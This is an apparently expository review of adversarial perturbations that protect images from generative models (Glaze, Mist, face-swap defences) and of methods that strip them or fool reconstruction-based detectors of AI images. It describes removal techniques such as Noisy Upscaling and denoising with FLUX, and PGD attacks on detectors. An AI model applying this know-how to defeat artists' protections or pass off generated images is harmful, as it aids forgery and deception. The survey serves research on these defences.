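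Salman and colleagues acknowledge that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo may remove the protection, and that the protection may not work on future models. Their suggested remedy depends on developers being willing to train new models to fail on photos with existing perturbations, in effect planting a backdoor for the photo owner's benefit.

### Glaze and Mist

Artists have a different problem, because a forger can fine-tune a model on a few of their works and then generate new pictures in their style. *Glaze* (2023), from the University of Chicago, describes a tool that concentrates the perturbation on style. It first uses an image generator to make a copy of the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. The copy shows the same scene, so its code differs from the original's mainly in style. Glaze then minimises

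‖E(x + δ) − E(copy in the other style)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

where LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how different the protected and original artworks look to people, p is the budget and α is a weight. A model fine-tuned on such works should learn the wrong style or an incoherent blend.

In a study by the Glaze team, artists judged the protection successful for 94.3% of Stable Diffusion imitations of current artists, compared with 4.6% for unprotected works. The figure was still 87.2% when Glaze had treated only a quarter of the forger's training images. In a survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% were willing to post works with this level of alteration.

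The protection's success rate stayed above 85% when the team added noise to the protected works or compressed them before fine-tuning, even when it then repaired the imitations with a denoiser or an upscaler. But artists also counted a poor-quality imitation as successful protection, and the team did not try repairing the artworks before fine-tuning, as a forger could.

Mist combines an encoder attack with an attack on the diffusion model. It solves

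maximise over δ: w · (diffusion model's training loss on x + δ) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

where y is a picture of the word "MIST" repeated many times and w is a weight. The budget is 17/255. Liang and Wu tested it on Van Gogh's paintings with two ways of teaching a model a style: textual inversion, which learns a new "word" without changing the model's weights, and DreamBooth, which changes the weights. The table shows precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the originals. In the "cropped" columns, the forger cut 64 pixels from each edge and enlarged the picture again.

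| Protection | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Encoder attack only | 4% | 72% | 26% | 58% |
| Diffusion attack only | 2% | 18% | 38% | 96% |
| Both (Mist's default) | 22% | 44% | 10% | 72% |

Liang and Wu describe Mist as robust to cropping, but a forger using DreamBooth regained most of their precision by cropping the protected pictures. Each figure comes from only 50 generated images.

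### Removing the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Anti-DreamBooth attacks the diffusion model instead of the encoder. The researchers acted as forgers, using methods that an unskilled person could copy and one more complex method that brought no significant advantage. For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected works and generated pictures for ten prompts.

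The most effective method from Hönig and colleagues, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to the protected artwork and then runs an upscaler, a model that enlarges and sharpens pictures. Because the upscaler was trained on noisy images, it removes the added noise and much of the protection with it. The Glaze team had used JPEG compression instead of noise, but Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnifies the flaws that compression leaves.

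Five online workers then compared each pair of imitations, one made from protected works and one from unprotected works, for quality or for style. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the imitation made from protected works, so 50% means the protection had no effect and 0% means it worked perfectly. With Noisy Upscaling, the median success rate was above 40% for all three tools.

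Glaze did poorly even when the forger made no attempt to remove it. The forger's success rate was 30%, while Hönig and colleagues calculated from Glaze's own evaluation that it should be at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning script, which an artist can't control.

Glaze's developers, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), found in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists who weren't already well represented in the generator's training data. Noisy Upscaling, by contrast, had similar success rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

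Hönig and colleagues also report that a forger who picks the best of four methods for each picture makes better imitations than those made from unprotected art. That comparison is unfair because the imitations from unprotected art were limited to one attempt per picture, so the results for single methods are better evidence. The study was small, and protection varied widely between artists. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

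A more general objection is that the artist has to protect the picture first, and a forger can then wait for a better way to remove the protection. The artist can't update copies that others have saved, which is also a problem with make-up added to photographs to fool face recognition.

### The toolmakers' reply

The Glaze team confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it. They pointed out that the method also removes detail from the artwork, so pictures with smooth, flat colours are more vulnerable than heavily textured ones, which lose more of their style along with the protection.

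The Glaze team disagreed that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and that artists are losing income now. Hönig and colleagues worry that a false sense of security will lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Both arguments can be right for different artists. In the Glaze team's survey, more than 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove work because of AI. For an artist who would post anyway, the only downside of weak protection is some loss of image quality, but it could mislead an artist who is deciding whether to post.

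According to the Glaze website, the tool is not a permanent solution, but adding noise doesn't break its protection. Hönig and colleagues, however, found that noise alone considerably weakened version 1.1.1.

Removal methods have continued to improve. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results against version 2.1. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a method from the same year that trains an autoencoder to output only the perturbation, then subtracts it from the picture.

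Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". They tested this on works protected with Mist, using a classifier to check whether the resulting imitations were in Van Gogh's style. When the forger left the protection in place, his style was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of imitations. After cleaning with the open model FLUX, this rose to 74.6%, though his style was the first guess for only 4.1%.

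They also conclude that LightShed fails against Mist, because viewers preferred images generated from unprotected pictures to those generated from LightShed's output. But this test used photographs of cats, and viewers didn't significantly prefer images generated from the unprotected photographs to those generated from the Mist-protected ones. Mist had no clear effect for LightShed to remove, so LightShed may have just damaged the pictures.

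### Protecting faces from deepfake generators

Similar protections exist for face photographs, and Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) published the first broad benchmark of them. They tested seven defences on eight generators, three that edit features such as age or hair and five that swap faces. The defences included Kos and colleagues' latent attack but not PhotoGuard, Glaze or Mist.

A person posting a photo doesn't know which generator someone will use on it, so the benchmark measures transfer efficiency:

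(disruption by a photo protected against another generator) / (disruption by a photo protected against this one)

The reported averages range from about 0.29 to 0.69. They may overstate the protection, because they include an image-quality score that can be above zero even when a defence does nothing. Measured by pixel error, protection had much less effect on StyleCLIP, a GAN-based editor, when it was made for a different editor. Photos protected with PGD against StyleCLIP changed its output by a mean squared error of 5.41. When the protection targeted DiffAE, a diffusion-based editor, the change in StyleCLIP's output works out at 0.0037.

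CMUA, a method that targets several generators at once, raised this to 0.0122. The paper lists the same figure for LEAT, another such method, and seven of the eight transfer scores for the two methods are identical. This could be a copying error, so the exact values need checking. But Baek and colleagues report a sharp decline for most pairs of generators.

Diffusion models also weaken the protection as they remove noise. When Baek and colleagues raised DiffAE's sampling steps from 10 to 200, the pixel error caused by PGD fell from 0.120 to 0.019. The latent attack remained much more effective at hiding identity. On DiffFace, a diffusion-based face swapper, it more than tripled the distance between the output and the person's real face, as measured by a face recognition network, compared with no protection. PGD increased that distance by only about 4%.

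### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

The VAE inside a generator can also help to identify the generator's pictures. Any picture that comes out of a decoder lies in that decoder's range, so encoding and decoding it again changes it very little. A real photograph usually changes more. AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, computes

error = LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

where D is the decoder, and flags images with a low error as generated. It needs no training. If the defender doesn't know which generator to expect, it tries several VAEs and uses the lowest error.

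Attacks on trained detectors of generated images had worked since 2020. AEROBLADE has no classifier to fool, but an attacker can raise the reconstruction error instead. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two related detectors, DIRE and LaRE², which train a classifier on reconstruction errors. DIRE gets its errors by running a diffusion model backwards and then forwards again, while LaRE² measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to the latent code. The researchers tested each detector on four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case.

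When the attacker knew neither the detector nor the generator used to train it, the detectors' average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors gave almost every image the same label. The averages don't show which label, and an attacker trying to pass generated images off as real succeeds only if it is "real".

They then tried two countermeasures. One, purification with a diffusion model, left the detectors' accuracy under attack near 50% in most settings. It also reduced accuracy on unattacked images to between 51% and 63%, because it erases the small errors that the detectors measure.

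Adversarial training did not protect DIRE, whose accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%. LaRE² reached 23% to 39% under attack on three generators but 90.3% on FLUX, where its accuracy on clean images was 98.1%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an attack changes the errors that each detector measures. The change was about 90% as large as the errors for DIRE but smaller for LaRE², especially on FLUX. The FLUX result suggests that some detectors of this kind can resist attack, though it needs testing with stronger adaptive attacks.

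In August 2026, two of AEROBLADE's inventors co-wrote *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, which tests AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy so that plain backgrounds count for less. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. One of the paper's two attacks moves the latent code away from its original position, and the other directly raises the LPIPS error. Both attacks need only a VAE, and the VAEs of open models are public.

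At a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, all three detectors generally did no better than guessing. Perturbations made with one VAE also worked when the detector used another. Light JPEG compression or blurring helped the detectors slightly, but heavier processing didn't. The study used only 300 generated images and 100 real ones.

The paper doesn't test a dedicated defence, but RDD has an optional score that helped, which measures how well the diffusion model can remove noise from the latent code. Attacked images are unusual inputs for the diffusion model, so this score became more reliable as the perturbation grew. It clearly weakened the attack on the latent code but did much less against the attack on LPIPS.

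### Watermarks written by the decoder

A company can also make its generator mark every picture it produces. Stable Signature, a 2023 method, fine-tunes the VAE's decoder so that its output contains a hidden string of bits that a separate network can read. The diffusion model stays the same, so each customer could receive a decoder with a different string. But anyone who has the model's weights could replace the decoder with an unmarked one. Regenerating a picture with another image model can also weaken watermarks, as Pleimling and colleagues found for other schemes.
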